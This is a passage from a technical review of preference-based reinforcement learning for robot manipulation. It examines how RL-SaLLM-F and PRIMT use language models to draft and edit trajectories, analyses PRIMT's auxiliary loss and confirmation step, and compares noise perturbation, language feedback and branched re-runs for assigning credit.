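Learning dynamics from preferences alone took far more labels. In small puzzle-like environments, a simple version of the approach produced recognisable but incorrect predictions after 1,000 labels and matched the true dynamics after a million. A script generated those labels by measuring the distance to the true next state. As *RENEW* acknowledges, this is a weaker form of ordinary supervised learning, since anyone who has the true next state could train on it directly. The approach makes more sense for correcting predictions that a person can see are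 wrong, such as a gripper passing through a door handle, when nobody has recorded the right outcome.

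## Drafting the first trajectories with a language model

A dynamics model learned only from recordings of aimless movement can't produce a good attempt at opening the door, but a language model can draft a rough one because its training text includes many descriptions of how people open doors and press buttons. It can write out a trajectory in which the gripper goes to the handle, closes and pulls, before any robot has done so. Two systems use such drafts in preference queries. RL-SaLLM-F uses the language model to write improved versions of recorded segments, and treats each one as better than the original. PRIMT uses it to write programs that produce whole attempts, which the answerer then judges like any other trajectory.

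### Improving on a recorded segment

In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024) first tried using a language model only to answer preference queries. They ran *PEBBLE* on a button-pressing task, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, replacing the script that usually gives the answers. The model's answers matched the script's on only 58.2% of queries, and the policy stayed poor throughout training. Some of the disagreement is probably over near-ties, where the script still chooses one option.

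Their method, RL-SaLLM-F, adds a drafting step:

1. A program turns two recorded segments into text, listing the positions of the gripper, the button and the target over ten steps.
2. The language model picks the segment that comes closer to achieving the goal, then compares the two again in the opposite order. If the answers conflict, the program discards the pair.
3. The language model writes a new ten-step segment that starts from the same state as the winner and is meant to do better.
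4. If the new segment has the right length and format, the program adds it to the dataset as preferred to the winner.

Nobody compares the draft with the winner in step 4. This helps early in training, because the draft can be better than both recordings even if the language model chose the wrong winner. However, the 34% to 38% of pairs that failed the check in step 2 got no draft, and these were the pairs the language model found hardest to rank.

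Tu and colleagues print one real exchange, with coordinates that run roughly from 0 to 1. In one recording, the gripper starts 0.36 units from the button and drifts to 0.39. In the other, it starts 0.51 units away and moves to 0.49. The first gripper is nearer, but the second is moving toward the button, so either recording could reasonably be preferred. The language model chose the second. In its draft, the gripper moves about 0.001 units per step for four steps, then jumps 0.51 units to the button in a single step. At the fastest pace in either recording, that trip would take about 35 steps, so the gripper could hardly have pressed the button from there in a realistic ten-step segment.

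Tu and colleagues accept such jumps. They argue that the reward model scores each state separately, so it can learn that a pressed button is good however the gripper got there. This would hold if the reward model received only current positions, but their states also include the positions at the previous step, so a single input shows that the gripper has just moved half a unit. Drafts also win every comparison they appear in, so the reward model can learn to reward anything peculiar to drafts. In the printed example, the gripper's coordinates exactly match the button's, which is probably impossible for a solid gripper.

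### How well RL-SaLLM-F worked

The main test covered eight Meta-World tasks, with 2,000 queries, 500,000 training steps and five random seeds. RL-SaLLM-F did about as well overall as PEBBLE with a scripted answerer, although it learned more slowly on some tasks. On the six tasks with printed success rates, it averaged 75%, ranging from 57% for pulling up a handle to 90% for opening a door. The best of three methods that compute rewards with pretrained image or video models averaged 55%, although it did better than RL-SaLLM-F at closing a drawer (100% compared with 74%). Tu and colleagues took the figures for these three methods from earlier work instead of rerunning them.

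The drafts seem to account for much of the performance. When Tu and colleagues removed them on four tasks but kept the double-checked answers, success rates were notably poor. When they kept the drafts and removed the answers about recorded pairs, the agent improved quickly at first but often became unstable later. Drafts show what success looks like but don't rank the policy's own mistakes, which may be why the recorded pairs were still necessary.

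Drafts also made the answerer more accurate. On the button task, its agreement with the script was 64.8% with the double check alone and 72.3% with drafts as well. The language model was the same, but a better reward led to a better policy, whose trajectories were easier to rank. A more direct test of the reward model used public recordings of three tasks from an agent with a 50% success rate. The reward model ranked 74.5% of pairs from these recordings correctly when its training included drafts and 66.9% when it didn't.

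Tu and colleagues also tried a network trained on 30 expert trajectories, but its drafts often worked less well than the language model's. On drawer opening, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o raised label accuracy from 73.9% to 80.1% and improved the drafts, at about 20 times the price. GPT-4o also labelled 28.5% of pairs as equal, compared with 0.8% for the smaller model. A full training run with GPT-4o-mini cost about $2.

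### Writing programs instead of coordinates

In PRIMT, Wang and colleagues do the drafting before training starts. They give a language model a description of the task, the robot and the workspace, and it works in three stages:

1. It divides the task into three to five phases, each with a subgoal and a type of movement. For a door, these could be approaching, gripping, pulling and letting go.
2. It writes Python code for each phase and chains the phases into one program.
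3. The program runs repeatedly with different starting positions, approach angles, heights and speeds.

The 200 resulting drafts go into the trajectory buffer before the first query. In their conference talk, Wang and colleagues describe the drafts as anchors for comparison, not as optimal demonstrations. A draft can therefore lose a comparison to another trajectory.

| | RL-SaLLM-F | PRIMT |
|---|---|---|
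| When drafting happens | After each usable query | Before training |
| What the language model writes | Ten steps of positions | A program that generates whole attempts |
| How the draft gets its label | The method assumes it is better | The answerer compares it with another trajectory |
| Where the draft goes | The preference dataset | The trajectory buffer |

Writing a program is easier than writing a hundred consistent positions, since a simple loop can move the gripper in small, even steps. For the door task, the prompt requires 100 smooth steps, no collisions with the table, and actions that match the changes in position. The program can still get the physics wrong, because it must also output the position of the door handle. If it calculates that position itself, the door opens whenever the code moves the handle, whether or not a real gripper could have held on.

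### Why a failed attempt is a useful opponent

Some of PRIMT's drafts fail. In some drafts for the button task, the robot approaches the button and makes a plausible attempt to press it but misses. Labelling such a draft as the better trajectory in every pair could mislead the reward model, but the draft can be very informative as one side of an ordinary comparison.

Two aimless attempts at the door, with true rewards of 0.03 and 0.02, gave a Bradley–Terry answerer a 50.25% chance of choosing the better one. Suppose a draft reaches the handle but fails to grip it, and earns a true reward of 1 for getting that far. The answerer then has a 73% chance of preferring it to the 0.02 attempt. If the learner starts out assigning equal probability to the true reward and its exact opposite, the answer about the draft has an information gain of about 0.15 bits, compared with about 0.00002 bits for the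 answer about the two aimless attempts.

Wang and colleagues also expect selection by ensemble disagreement to favour these pairs. Their reason is that the members of an untrained ensemble give similar scores to two aimless recordings, whose states are much alike, but can disagree widely about a recording and a draft.

Failed drafts can also help with credit assignment. When a draft that touches the handle without pulling it is paired with a successful draft, both reach the handle, so the answer has to reflect something that happened afterwards. The answers can then be used to distinguish the two rewards.

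This depends on the answerer recognising partial progress. If the true reward is given only for an open door, a script scores the failed draft and the aimless recording the same. A person would probably still prefer the failed draft, so the reward model needs successful drafts or recordings to learn that pulling is worth more than hovering near the handle.

AI answerers also vary in this respect. Wang and colleagues show two attempts that both leave the door shut. GPT-4o couldn't choose between them from images, but from coordinates it preferred the arm that moved steadily towards the handle. In another pair, where only one attempt opened the door, GPT-4o chose correctly from images but concluded from coordinates that both had succeeded.

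### How Wang and colleagues tested PRIMT

PRIMT's answerer combines the two kinds of judgement. GPT-4o compares each pair of trajectories several times in different orders, using numerical data and, separately, selected key frames. A majority vote settles each kind of judgement. If the two results conflict, weighted rules resolve the conflict using the confidence in each result and how much the trajectories differ in appearance or movement. If confidence is low for both, the pair counts as undecided.

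The experiments covered eight simulated tasks:

- **Meta-World:** pressing a button, opening a door and sweeping an object into a target area.
- **ManiSkill**, another suite of manipulation problems: picking up an object, stacking cubes and inserting a peg.
- **DeepMind Control:** balancing a one-legged hopper and making a two-legged robot walk.

Every method used *PEBBLE* for the training loop and trained the policy with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience. Each had up to 20,000 labels and five random seeds per task. The competing methods included RL-SaLLM-F; RL-VLM-F, which judged images alone; and PrefCLM, which combined scoring programs written by several language models. Another baseline gave GPT-4o the numbers and images together, without PRIMT's rules for combining judgements. The last was a scripted oracle that labelled pairs using the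 true reward.

PRIMT outperformed all the methods that relied on AI answerers. It was generally close to the oracle and did better on the sweeping and peg-insertion tasks. The oracle had perfect labels but no synthesised trajectories, so it is not an upper limit. Wang and colleagues don't report an experiment that gives the oracle the same synthesised trajectories, which would have shown how much they help when the labels are already perfect.

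RL-SaLLM-F struggled early in training on the ManiSkill tasks, where PRIMT's final performance was 109% higher, compared with 32% on Meta-World and 19% on DeepMind Control. Wang and colleagues blame the assumption that drafts are always better, since it is hard for a language model to write good positions directly for robots with many variables. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the assumption, because PRIMT also has a stronger answerer and an additional method for editing trajectories. PRIMT's reported settings also use 100-step segments, so RL-SaLLM-F apparently had to write drafts ten times as long as those in its own experiments.

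### What removing the drafts changed

The best evidence about PRIMT's drafts comes from runs without them on two tasks, opening a door and picking up an object. Without drafts, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached similar final performance. More pairs also went undecided, as one would expect if drafts make early questions easier. Both versions included *PEBBLE*'s initial exploration, so the drafts helped even after the agent had explored on its own.

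Removing other parts of PRIMT had a more lasting effect. Final performance dropped significantly without the edited trajectories, and it also dropped when the system no longer used its rules to combine the two kinds of judgement. PRIMT's lead over its competitors therefore can't be credited to the drafts alone, or even to trajectory synthesis alone.

The faster start also has two possible explanations, because the buffer supplies both the queries and the policy's training data. PRIMT's drafts may help by improving the queries, but they also contain actions, so SAC can learn from a successful draft much as it would from a demonstration. Removing the drafts removes both benefits. Using the drafts in queries but keeping them out of the policy's training data would separate the two effects. It would also prevent SAC from learning false physics from a draft in which the door opens too easily.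 RL-SaLLM-F avoids this problem because its drafts contain no actions and only the reward model trains on them.

The drafts' share of the buffer shrinks as training continues. On the door task, 200 drafts of 100 steps total 20,000 steps, twice as many as *PEBBLE* usually collects before its first query. After 500,000 steps of the agent's own experience, the drafts would make up less than 4% of the buffer. This fits the finding that they mainly affect the beginning of training.

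### The two-arm task, the real robot and the cost

Wang and colleagues also tried PRIMT on a harder simulated task, in which two arms put a peg into a hole. Its final success rate was 64%, compared with 78% for the oracle and 33% for RL-VLM-F. They also trained policies in simulation and transferred them to a real Kinova Jaco arm. PRIMT's policy lifted a block in 7 of 10 trials and stacked one in 6 of 10, while PrefCLM's policy succeeded in 4 and 2 trials, respectively. With so few trials, the difference on either task could be due to chance. None of these tests included a version of PRIMT without drafts, so they are evidence only for the whole system.

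A run of PRIMT cost about $120 in model usage on Meta-World, $80 on ManiSkill and $124 on DeepMind Control, 38% to 47% more than the two methods it was compared with on cost. Drafting is probably a small part of this cost, because one program can produce many trajectories while the answerer judges thousands of pairs several times each. With GPT-4o-mini, the cost fell by 94% and performance by 16% to 26%.

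Wang and colleagues estimate that human answers would cost $1,000 to $2,000, so they put the saving at over 92%. But this assumes that people would also have to label 20,000 pairs, at 5 to 10 cents each. Tu and colleagues used 2,000 queries, which would cost $100 to $200 to have people answer at the same rates, about as much as PRIMT. Drafts could also be useful with human answerers if they reduce the number of confusing early questions, but neither team trained a reward model on human answers.

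### Using a warm-up reward instead

*SPEAR* (2026) gets purposeful early behaviour without drafted trajectories. A vision-language model writes a rough reward for progress such as approaching an object, lining up with it and touching it. The policy trains on this reward while the system collects preferences. Once the reward it earns has stopped improving for a set number of episodes, the policy switches to the reward learned from preferences.

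With this approach, every trajectory in a query comes from the agent's own behaviour, so none shows a gripper jumping across the table. But the robot has to practise before it produces anything worth comparing. A poor warm-up reward could also bias all the early recordings in the same way, whereas a poor draft affects only the queries and policy updates that use it.

Unsupervised exploration is also still used. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) keeps it to avoid learning from a nearly empty buffer, and justifies this by noting that its experiments run in simulation. On a real robot, exploration takes time and wears out parts, so drafts are most useful there, provided that the program's model of how a door moves is accurate enough.

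## Editing a few steps to find what the preference was about

Drafted trajectories make the early questions easier to answer, but an answer about a 100-step attempt still doesn't show which steps decided it. PRIMT therefore also uses its language model during training. When the answerer clearly prefers one trajectory, the language model copies it, makes the copy worse at a step that seems to have mattered, and leaves the rest unchanged. The original and the copy form a new pair, like A and A′ in the four-step example, and only a few steps can explain why one is better.

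### From a clear answer to a confirmed copy

Wang and colleagues call this hindsight augmentation. It runs as follows:

1. The answerer compares two trajectories and clearly prefers one.
2. The language model lists the steps of the preferred trajectory that seem to have decided the answer.
3. It picks one of those steps and makes a small change there that should make the trajectory worse, such as closing the gripper late or moving the hand slightly off target.
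4. It may lightly smooth the two or three steps on either side, so that the arm doesn't jump.
5. A program adds up how far the edited states and actions have moved from the originals, and discards copies that changed too much.
6. The language model compares each remaining copy with the original, several times and in different orders. The program keeps the copy only if the majority prefers the original.

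Repeating the edit gives several copies of the same trajectory, and PRIMT keeps at most five. If every answer led to five confirmed copies, the edited pairs would outnumber the ordinary ones five to one.

For step 2, a program suggests candidates by looking for points where the robot nearly stops, where its path departs sharply from a smoothed version of itself, or where one phase of movement gives way to another. On Meta-World this gives 10 to 20 key steps per trajectory, including the first and last. These rules suit the door task, because an arm tends to slow down when it grips and lets go. They are less suited to an arm that sweeps smoothly past someone's face, because its movement may not change at the closest point. The language model can choose a step that isn't on the list, but it has to find that step without the program's help.

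The size filter in step 5 uses the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in every coordinate, so its results depend on how the coordinates are scaled. In PRIMT's format for the door task, positions run from 0 to 1, and the gripper is 0 when closed and 1 when open. Opening the gripper during the pull counts as a change of 1, while moving the hand by a twentieth of the workspace counts as 0.05. Unless the coordinates are rescaled first, a strict threshold would reject the gripper edit, which is more informative, and keep the small shift in position. The paper doesn't give its threshold.

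### What the confirmation step checks

Wang and colleagues describe the edits as reversing the original preference, but step 6 compares the edited copy with the trajectory it came from, not with the one that lost the original comparison. Suppose the robot opened the door in trajectory A and stayed still in trajectory B. A copy of A in which the gripper pauses before closing is slightly worse than A but still much better than B. The copy passes the check in step 6, even though pausing had nothing to do with why A was preferred to B.

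Both edits the paper illustrates are of this kind. In one, the robot holds a cube longer before releasing it, and in the other it pauses before grasping. Such pairs teach the reward model that delays are bad, which is useful late in training, when most attempts succeed and differ mainly in smoothness. To find out why a success beat a failure, the edit has to turn the success into a failure. A builder could test for this by also comparing the edited copy with B. If the copy no longer wins, the original preference depended on the edited step.

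The label also doesn't record how much worse the copy is. If a pause lowers the reward by 0.1, an annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model would prefer the original only 52% of the time, but PRIMT records a definite win, just as it would for a lost grip. To bring the loss on that pair down to 0.1, the reward model must assign rewards about 2.25 apart to two states that the size filter has kept nearly identical. A reward that changes this steeply over a centimetre could easily mislead the policy.

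The check uses only coordinates, which had already led GPT-4o to mistake a failed attempt for an open door. GPT-4o also wrote the edits in these experiments, so the same mistake about what matters could lead it to write a bad edit and then confirm it.

### The auxiliary loss

PRIMT trains the reward model on the edited pairs with an additional loss. Let $d_t$ be the predicted reward of the original at step $t$ minus that of the copy at the same step. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for a pair that the original wins is

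$$L_{\text{pref}}=\log\Big(1+e^{-\sum_t d_t}\Big)$$

and the auxiliary loss is

$$L_{\text{aux}}=\underbrace{\sum_t H_t\log\big(1+e^{-d_t}\big)}_{\text{contrast}}+\underbrace{\sum_t(1-H_t)\,d_t^2}_{\text{consistency}}$$

where $H_t$ is 1 at the edited steps and 0 everywhere else. The contrast term falls as the original scores higher than the copy at the edited steps. The consistency term penalises any difference in reward at the other steps. Training minimises $L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda L_{\text{aux}}$, with the weight $\lambda$ chosen to make the two losses similar in size. Wang and colleagues don't give its value.

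The consistency term is meant to keep credit away from the unedited steps. When only one step has changed, it does nothing. PRIMT's reward model scores one step at a time, so identical steps get identical scores and $d_t$ is zero at all of them. They had already cancelled in the ordinary loss for the same reason. If step $k$ is the edited one, both losses reduce to the same expression:

$$L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda L_{\text{aux}}=(1+\lambda)\log\big(1+e^{-d_k}\big)$$

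Adding the auxiliary loss then has the same effect as counting the pair $1+\lambda$ times. In the four-step example, where A′ replaces only the pull, the reward that gives 0.25 to every step of A has an ordinary loss of 0.58 and an auxiliary loss of 0.58. For the true reward, both losses are 0.31. With $\lambda=1$ the total doubles in both cases, so the pair gets more weight but doesn't identify the decisive step any better.

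The consistency term can have an effect if the reward model's input covers more than the current step. Meta-World's states normally include the positions from the previous step, so an edit at step 3 should also alter the input at step 4. A reward model that takes a whole stretch of the trajectory as input could score every later step differently after an edit.

Two details of the printed losses matter for implementation. The auxiliary loss applies the reward model to states only, so an edit that changes only an action would leave $d_k$ at zero whatever the model learned. The code should pass in the action too. The ordinary loss also has its two labels swapped, as noted earlier, while the auxiliary loss has them the right way round. As printed, the two losses therefore work against each other, and with $\lambda=1$ and one edited step, their combined value is lowest when the gap between original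 and copy is zero.

### When several steps change

The auxiliary consistency loss helps concentrate credit on the edited step when smoothing also changes its neighbours. Suppose the language model edits one step and smooths three on either side. The ordinary loss corrects all seven changed steps equally, so the edited step gets only a seventh of the total correction. The consistency loss penalises reward gaps between the original and changed versions of the six smoothed steps. If $\lambda=1$ and the seven gaps can vary freely, then when the gap at the edited step reaches 1, the total loss is lowest with a gap of about 0.09 at each smoothed step. Under the ordinary loss alone, all seven gaps would have grown to 1 together.

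Wang and colleagues intend this concentration of credit. It helps only if the smoothed steps are worth the same as the originals. If the gripper starts to slip during one of them, the consistency term shifts the blame for the slip to the marked step.

If the language model marks several steps as edited, the contrast term spreads credit among them. Suppose it marks two steps but only one matters, so the true gaps are 1 and 0. A reward model could instead learn gaps of 0.5 and 0.5, and the ordinary loss would still be 0.31 because the total is the same. The contrast term is 1.01 for the true gaps and 0.95 for the even split, so minimising it pushes the reward model towards the even split. For a fixed total, the term is always lowest when the marked steps share the credit equally. Edits should therefore be as short as possible, and a program should mark only the step that the language model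 set out to change.

Delays cause a further problem, because both terms compare steps with the same number. Suppose the original is approach, grip, pull, let go, and the language model inserts a pause to give approach, hover, grip, pull. If the program marks only step 2 as edited, the consistency term compares pulling with gripping at step 3, and letting go with pulling at step 4. With true rewards of 0, 0, 1, 0, this adds a penalty of 2. The reward of 0.25 per step adds no penalty, so the loss trains the model towards a flat reward. Marking steps 3 and 4 as edited doesn't help, since the contrast term would then train the model to rank letting go above pulling. The later steps have to stay at their original times, as PRIMT's procedure requires, and the arm has to make up the lost time during the smoothed steps.

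### What changed without the edits or the loss

On the two tasks used to test the drafts, opening a door and picking up an object, removing either the auxiliary loss or the edits significantly lowered final performance. Wang and colleagues report that the edits still helped somewhat without the auxiliary loss.

They also measured how well the learned rewards matched the true ones step by step, using the coefficient

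$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t(r_t-\hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t(r_t-\bar r)^2}$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward, $\hat r_t$ the learned one and $\bar r$ the average true reward. A perfect match gives 1. A reward model that outputs the average at every step gives 0, as the reward of 0.25 per step does in the four-step example. A negative value means that the learned reward is further from the truth than a constant would be.

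| Task | PRIMT | Edits without the auxiliary loss | No edits | RL-VLM-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Pick up an object (PickSingleYCB) | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 | −0.05 |
| Stack cubes | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 | −1.50 |
| Press a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 | −0.61 |
| Open a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 | −4.72 |
| Sweep an object into a target | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.73 | −0.27 |
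| Two-legged walking | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −2.29 |

The table covers seven of the eight tasks, leaving out the one-legged hopper. PRIMT's rewards match best on all seven, with a large lead on some tasks, such as stacking cubes, and a small one on others, such as sweeping. We can learn little about editing from the comparison with RL-VLM-F, because that method judges images, learns its reward with a different kind of network and makes no synthetic trajectories.

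Without the auxiliary loss, edits improved the match on five of the seven tasks, though on stacking cubes the result was worse than a constant with or without edits. Edits lowered the match from 0.34 to 0.01 on picking up an object and from 0.15 to −1.19 on opening a door. The median across the seven tasks is 0.19 with edits alone and 0.23 with none.

The edits hurt the match on the same two tasks that Wang and colleagues used for their policy experiments, where they say the edits still helped. These results may conflict because $R^2$ penalises errors of scale that may not affect the policy. The differences may also be partly noise, since the table gives single values with no spread between runs. Either way, adding edited pairs to an ordinary preference dataset isn't a safe improvement by itself.

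It is less clear why the auxiliary loss made such a difference. For a single edited step it only adds weight to the pair, so the gain must come from that extra weight, from correcting the effects of smoothing, or from edits that covered several steps. The missing experiment would leave out the auxiliary loss and give each edited pair a weight of $1+\lambda$ in the ordinary loss. If this worked as well, the auxiliary loss could be dropped. If it did worse, the auxiliary loss would be contributing more than extra weight, and the way the program marks and smooths the steps would be worth careful attention.

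### The edits that made no difference

In step 6, PRIMT discards every copy that the language model doesn't rate worse than the original. Some of these are failed edits, but others would be useful. Suppose the decisive step is either the grip or the pull, with equal probability, and the language model edits the grip. The grip was decisive if the original wins, and the pull was decisive if there is no difference. If the answers are reliable, either result gives one bit of information, but PRIMT uses only the first, so it gets half a bit per edit on average.

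The discarded copies would also make the consistency term useful. The term is already zero at unchanged steps. Where the language model changed a step but the change made no difference, a penalty of $d_k^2$ would train the reward model to score the two versions alike. This works faster than labelling the pair as a tie in the ordinary loss. If the reward model wrongly puts a gap of 0.25 between the two versions of the approach, the gradient with respect to that gap is 0.06 for the tie and 0.5 for the squared penalty.

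A "no difference" judgement from a language model needs more checking than one from a perfect script, because the model may have missed a real difference in the coordinates. A sensible rule would be to keep a tie only when repeated comparisons agree on it. A model that almost never reports ties, like GPT-4o-mini, would be little help here. It would also make the confirmation step less reliable, because it would label almost every harmless edit as better or worse.

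### Random changes instead of chosen ones

Each of PRIMT's copies takes several calls to a language model. A much cheaper way of making worse alternatives is to add noise to a good trajectory, as Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, do. A person guides a robot arm through a task by hand, and a program deforms the recorded path $\xi$ at random:

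$$\hat\xi=\xi+M\varepsilon,\qquad M=(A^\top A)^{-1}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ contains one random number per step, and the matrix $A$ computes the accelerations along a path. Multiplying by $M$ spreads each random push smoothly over the neighbouring steps. On a five-step path, a push of 1 cm at the middle step moves the five positions by 0.64, 1.43, 1.86, 1.43 and 0.64 cm. The reward model then trains on pairs that rank the demonstration above each of its noisy copies.

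Nobody compares the noisy copies with the original, and the noise changes every step, so the labels don't show which steps mattered. Even if the person doesn't care how the arm approaches the door, training lowers the reward for every approach except the one they happened to use. This is acceptable for a robot that only has to repeat what it was shown, but it doesn't help determine whether the approach or the pull mattered.

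Mehta and Losey tested the idea with 15 simulated people who taught a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee while either staying close to the table or avoiding a laptop. They measured the regret of the arm's final path. Given only six demonstrations, their method had higher regret than behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions without learning a reward. Noisy copies of a demonstration were therefore not enough to justify learning a reward.

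The method did much better when it combined two demonstrations with two corrections and two preferences. This version had lower regret than behaviour cloning and every version with only one or two kinds of feedback. In a study with 15 real participants and three tasks, it had lower regret than two of the three methods it was compared with on every task, and lower regret than the third on one task. These results support mixing different kinds of feedback, but they don't show how much the noisy copies contributed.

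Corrections are the part of the method most like PRIMT's edits. A person watches the robot and pushes the arm onto a better path for a short stretch. The program labels the corrected stretch as better than the robot's original motion there and better than noisy copies of the correction. The person chooses where the two trajectories differ and makes the change physically, on a real arm. In the simulations, corrections alone led to lower regret than demonstrations alone or preferences alone. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing, since the robot updates its reward after each correction, while all the demonstrations arrive before it has learned anything. The precise location of each correction may also have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

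The assumption that noise makes a trajectory worse also fails when the demonstrator has a consistent limitation. Mehta and Losey give the example of a person who can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops short of the goal. A noisy copy that ends a little further on is better, but it is still labelled as worse. PRIMT's confirmation step could in principle catch such a case, which is a good reason to include it despite the extra work.

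### Saying what should change

A person can also describe the edit in words. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, show someone a single trajectory and ask for a remark such as "move farther from the stove". Such a remark includes the reason for the preference, unlike a choice between two trajectories, which gives at most one bit of information.

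The system first has to learn what such remarks mean. Yang and colleagues trained it on pairs of trajectories, where each pair came with a sentence describing how trajectory B differs from trajectory A. One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers $\phi$, and another turns each sentence into a list $\psi$ of the same length. Training makes $\psi^\top(\phi_B-\phi_A)$ large when the sentence fits the pair, so the $\psi$ for "farther from the stove" gives a direction in which $\phi$ can change. On unseen pairs and sentences, this product had the right sign about 85% of the time in one simulator and 83% in the other.

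The system can use the result to find a better trajectory. After each remark, it searches a fixed set of trajectories for the one whose difference from the current trajectory fits the remark best. Over 15 rounds with simulated remarks, this raised the true reward in both simulators but didn't reach the best possible trajectory. Each search uses only the latest remark, so the robot can cycle between several good trajectories.

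The system doesn't need an improved trajectory for reward learning. It adds $\psi$ to $\phi$ and trains the reward model to score the resulting point above the original. It also trains the model to score that point above those that other remarks would have produced, because if the person asked for more distance from the stove rather than more speed, the extra distance is probably the bigger improvement. The system thus infers which change would matter most from the person's choice of remark, whereas PRIMT relies on a language model's prediction.

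In a study with people and a real robot, language feedback received subjective scores 23.9% higher on average than ordinary comparisons and was 11.3% more time-efficient.

However, like the ticked reasons in the driving study, a remark identifies a criterion but not when it applied. The reward formula scores the code for the whole trajectory and doesn't assign the remark to particular steps. The system also handles only the differences covered by its training sentences, such as height, speed and distance. To handle a complaint that the gripper let go too early, it would need examples of that kind of mistake.

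A request to improve a trajectory is also harder to carry out than a request to add a flaw. One lost grip is enough to spoil a successful attempt to open a door, but turning a failed attempt into a success means getting every step right. PRIMT takes advantage of this difference by adding flaws, so it needs a good trajectory to start from. If the original attempt is already aimless, the reward model learns very little from comparing it with a slightly more aimless copy.

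### Consequences that an edit leaves out

PRIMT takes the outline of its procedure from structural causal models, which describe how changing one variable affects others. Such a model answers a "what if?" question in three stages: working out the circumstances from what happened (abduction), changing one variable (action), and recomputing everything that depends on it (prediction). Wang and colleagues use the same three names, but in the prediction stage they only ask the language model whether the edited copy is worse. The states after the edit stay as recorded, apart from a few that are smoothed.

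Suppose the language model edits the grip in trajectory A so that the gripper misses the handle. The recorded positions of the door don't change, so the edited copy shows the door swinging open with nothing holding it. Under the true rewards of 0, 0, 1, 0, the original and the copy have the same total, and a script would label the pair a tie. A language model is likely to prefer the original, since missing the handle is plainly a mistake. The reward model then learns to reward gripping itself, because the grip is the only step where the two differ. An agent trained on that reward could collect it indefinitely by holding the handle and never pulling.

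How much this matters depends on the task. In the coffee-carrying tasks that Mehta and Losey used, the reward depends on where the arm is at each moment, so changing a position doesn't require recomputing anything later. Edits to height, speed or distance from an obstacle are fairly safe for the same reason, but edits to contact are not, because whether the gripper holds the handle determines where the door will be for the rest of the trajectory. Yang and colleagues pick an improved trajectory from a fixed set of simulator runs, so each candidate already includes the consequences of its actions, but it may differ from the original at every step.

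Running the arm onward from the missed grip would show the door staying shut, and the comparison would reflect the consequences of missing it. But the two trajectories would differ at every step from the grip onwards, so the loss would again spread the credit over many steps.

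## Re-running from a shared state

To find out what a missed grip leads to, a system can return to the state just before the grip, make the arm miss, and let the environment run from there. This produces a branched trajectory, which shares its beginning with the original but has its own ending. The environment produces every state after the branch, so the trajectory can't show a door swinging open with nothing holding it, as an edited copy could.

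Making a pair takes four steps:

1. Restore the environment to the state just before the chosen step.
2. Take one action, and let a policy continue to the end of the episode.
3. Restore the same state, take a different action, and let the same policy continue.
4. Compare how the two runs turned out.

### What the comparison measures

In the four-step door example, the true rewards for approaching, gripping, pulling and letting go are 0, 0, 1 and 0. Suppose the system branches at the second step, so that the gripper closes on the handle in one run and misses it in the other. Neither action earns any reward, but the policy goes on to open the door in 80% of runs after a grip and in only 30% after a miss, by trying again. Branching measures the difference between these success rates, 0.5.

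The two figures are action values. An action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy. It is useful for choosing actions but is a bad substitute for reward. A reward model that output 0.8 whenever the gripper held the handle would again favour holding on over pulling.

The change in value from one state to the next is much safer. If the policy grips successfully 60% of the time, the state before the grip is worth $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.3=0.6$. The grip raises this to 0.8, so its credit is 0.2, which is its advantage under this policy. Holding on for longer gets no further credit, because the value stays about the same. Adding such differences to the true reward is a case of potential shaping, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

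If the dynamics are predictable, complete branches also avoid the dispute over partial return and regret, since both runs start in the same state and continue to the end.

### Averaging out chance

An arm with a good grip can still slip, and one that misses can recover, so with one continuation per action, the grip looks better in only 56% of comparisons. The miss looks better in 6%, and both runs end the same way in the other 38%. With five continuations of each action, comparing how many end with the door open ranks the actions correctly 92% of the time and wrongly 2% of the time.

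Small differences are much harder to measure. If the alternative is a looser grip that leads to an open door 70% of the time, five continuations of each rank the two correctly in only half of all comparisons, and wrongly in 23%. With success rates $p$ and $q$ and $K$ continuations of each action, the standard error of the measured gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}{K}}$$

Reducing it to half the gap of 0.1 takes about 150 continuations per action.

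A continuation from a random step takes about half as long as a full run. Testing one alternative at every step of a 100-step trajectory, with five continuations each for the original action and the alternative, would therefore take about as much compute as 500 full runs, which is why the choice of branch points matters so much.

### The steps after the branch

When the Bradley–Terry loss compares two complete branches, their shared beginning cancels out, but every later step gets the same correction. If they branch at step 20 of 100, the loss spreads the credit across the grip and the 80 steps that follow it.

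One solution is to use the continuations only to score the action at the branch. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models that solve mathematical problems. It estimates the value of each intermediate state by averaging the results of several continuations, then credits each reasoning step with the change in value. It doesn't train on the continuations, because the steps inside them haven't been assigned credit. The alternative is to branch again later, which requires more runs.

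### Where to branch, who continues and who judges

Branching at every step produces many ties, because most steps have little effect on the outcome. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most of the reasoning steps they tested on MATH, a set of competition problems, barely changed the model's chance of solving the problem. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) compares ways of choosing branch points for an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where the agent can either use a stored skill or act without it. Branching at every skill call left substantially fewer usable pairs per game than branching at random, because many calls did not change the outcome. Branching where the policy was most uncertain kept about as many pairs as random branching, and more of them favoured using the skill.

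Other methods use knowledge of the task. *BranPO* (2026) branches near the end of web-search runs, where it reports that errors concentrate, and *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) divides a fixed budget among intermediate states according to information gain. If a single mistake spoiled a run, binary search can also locate it. If the policy usually still succeeds when re-run from step 50, the mistake probably came later.

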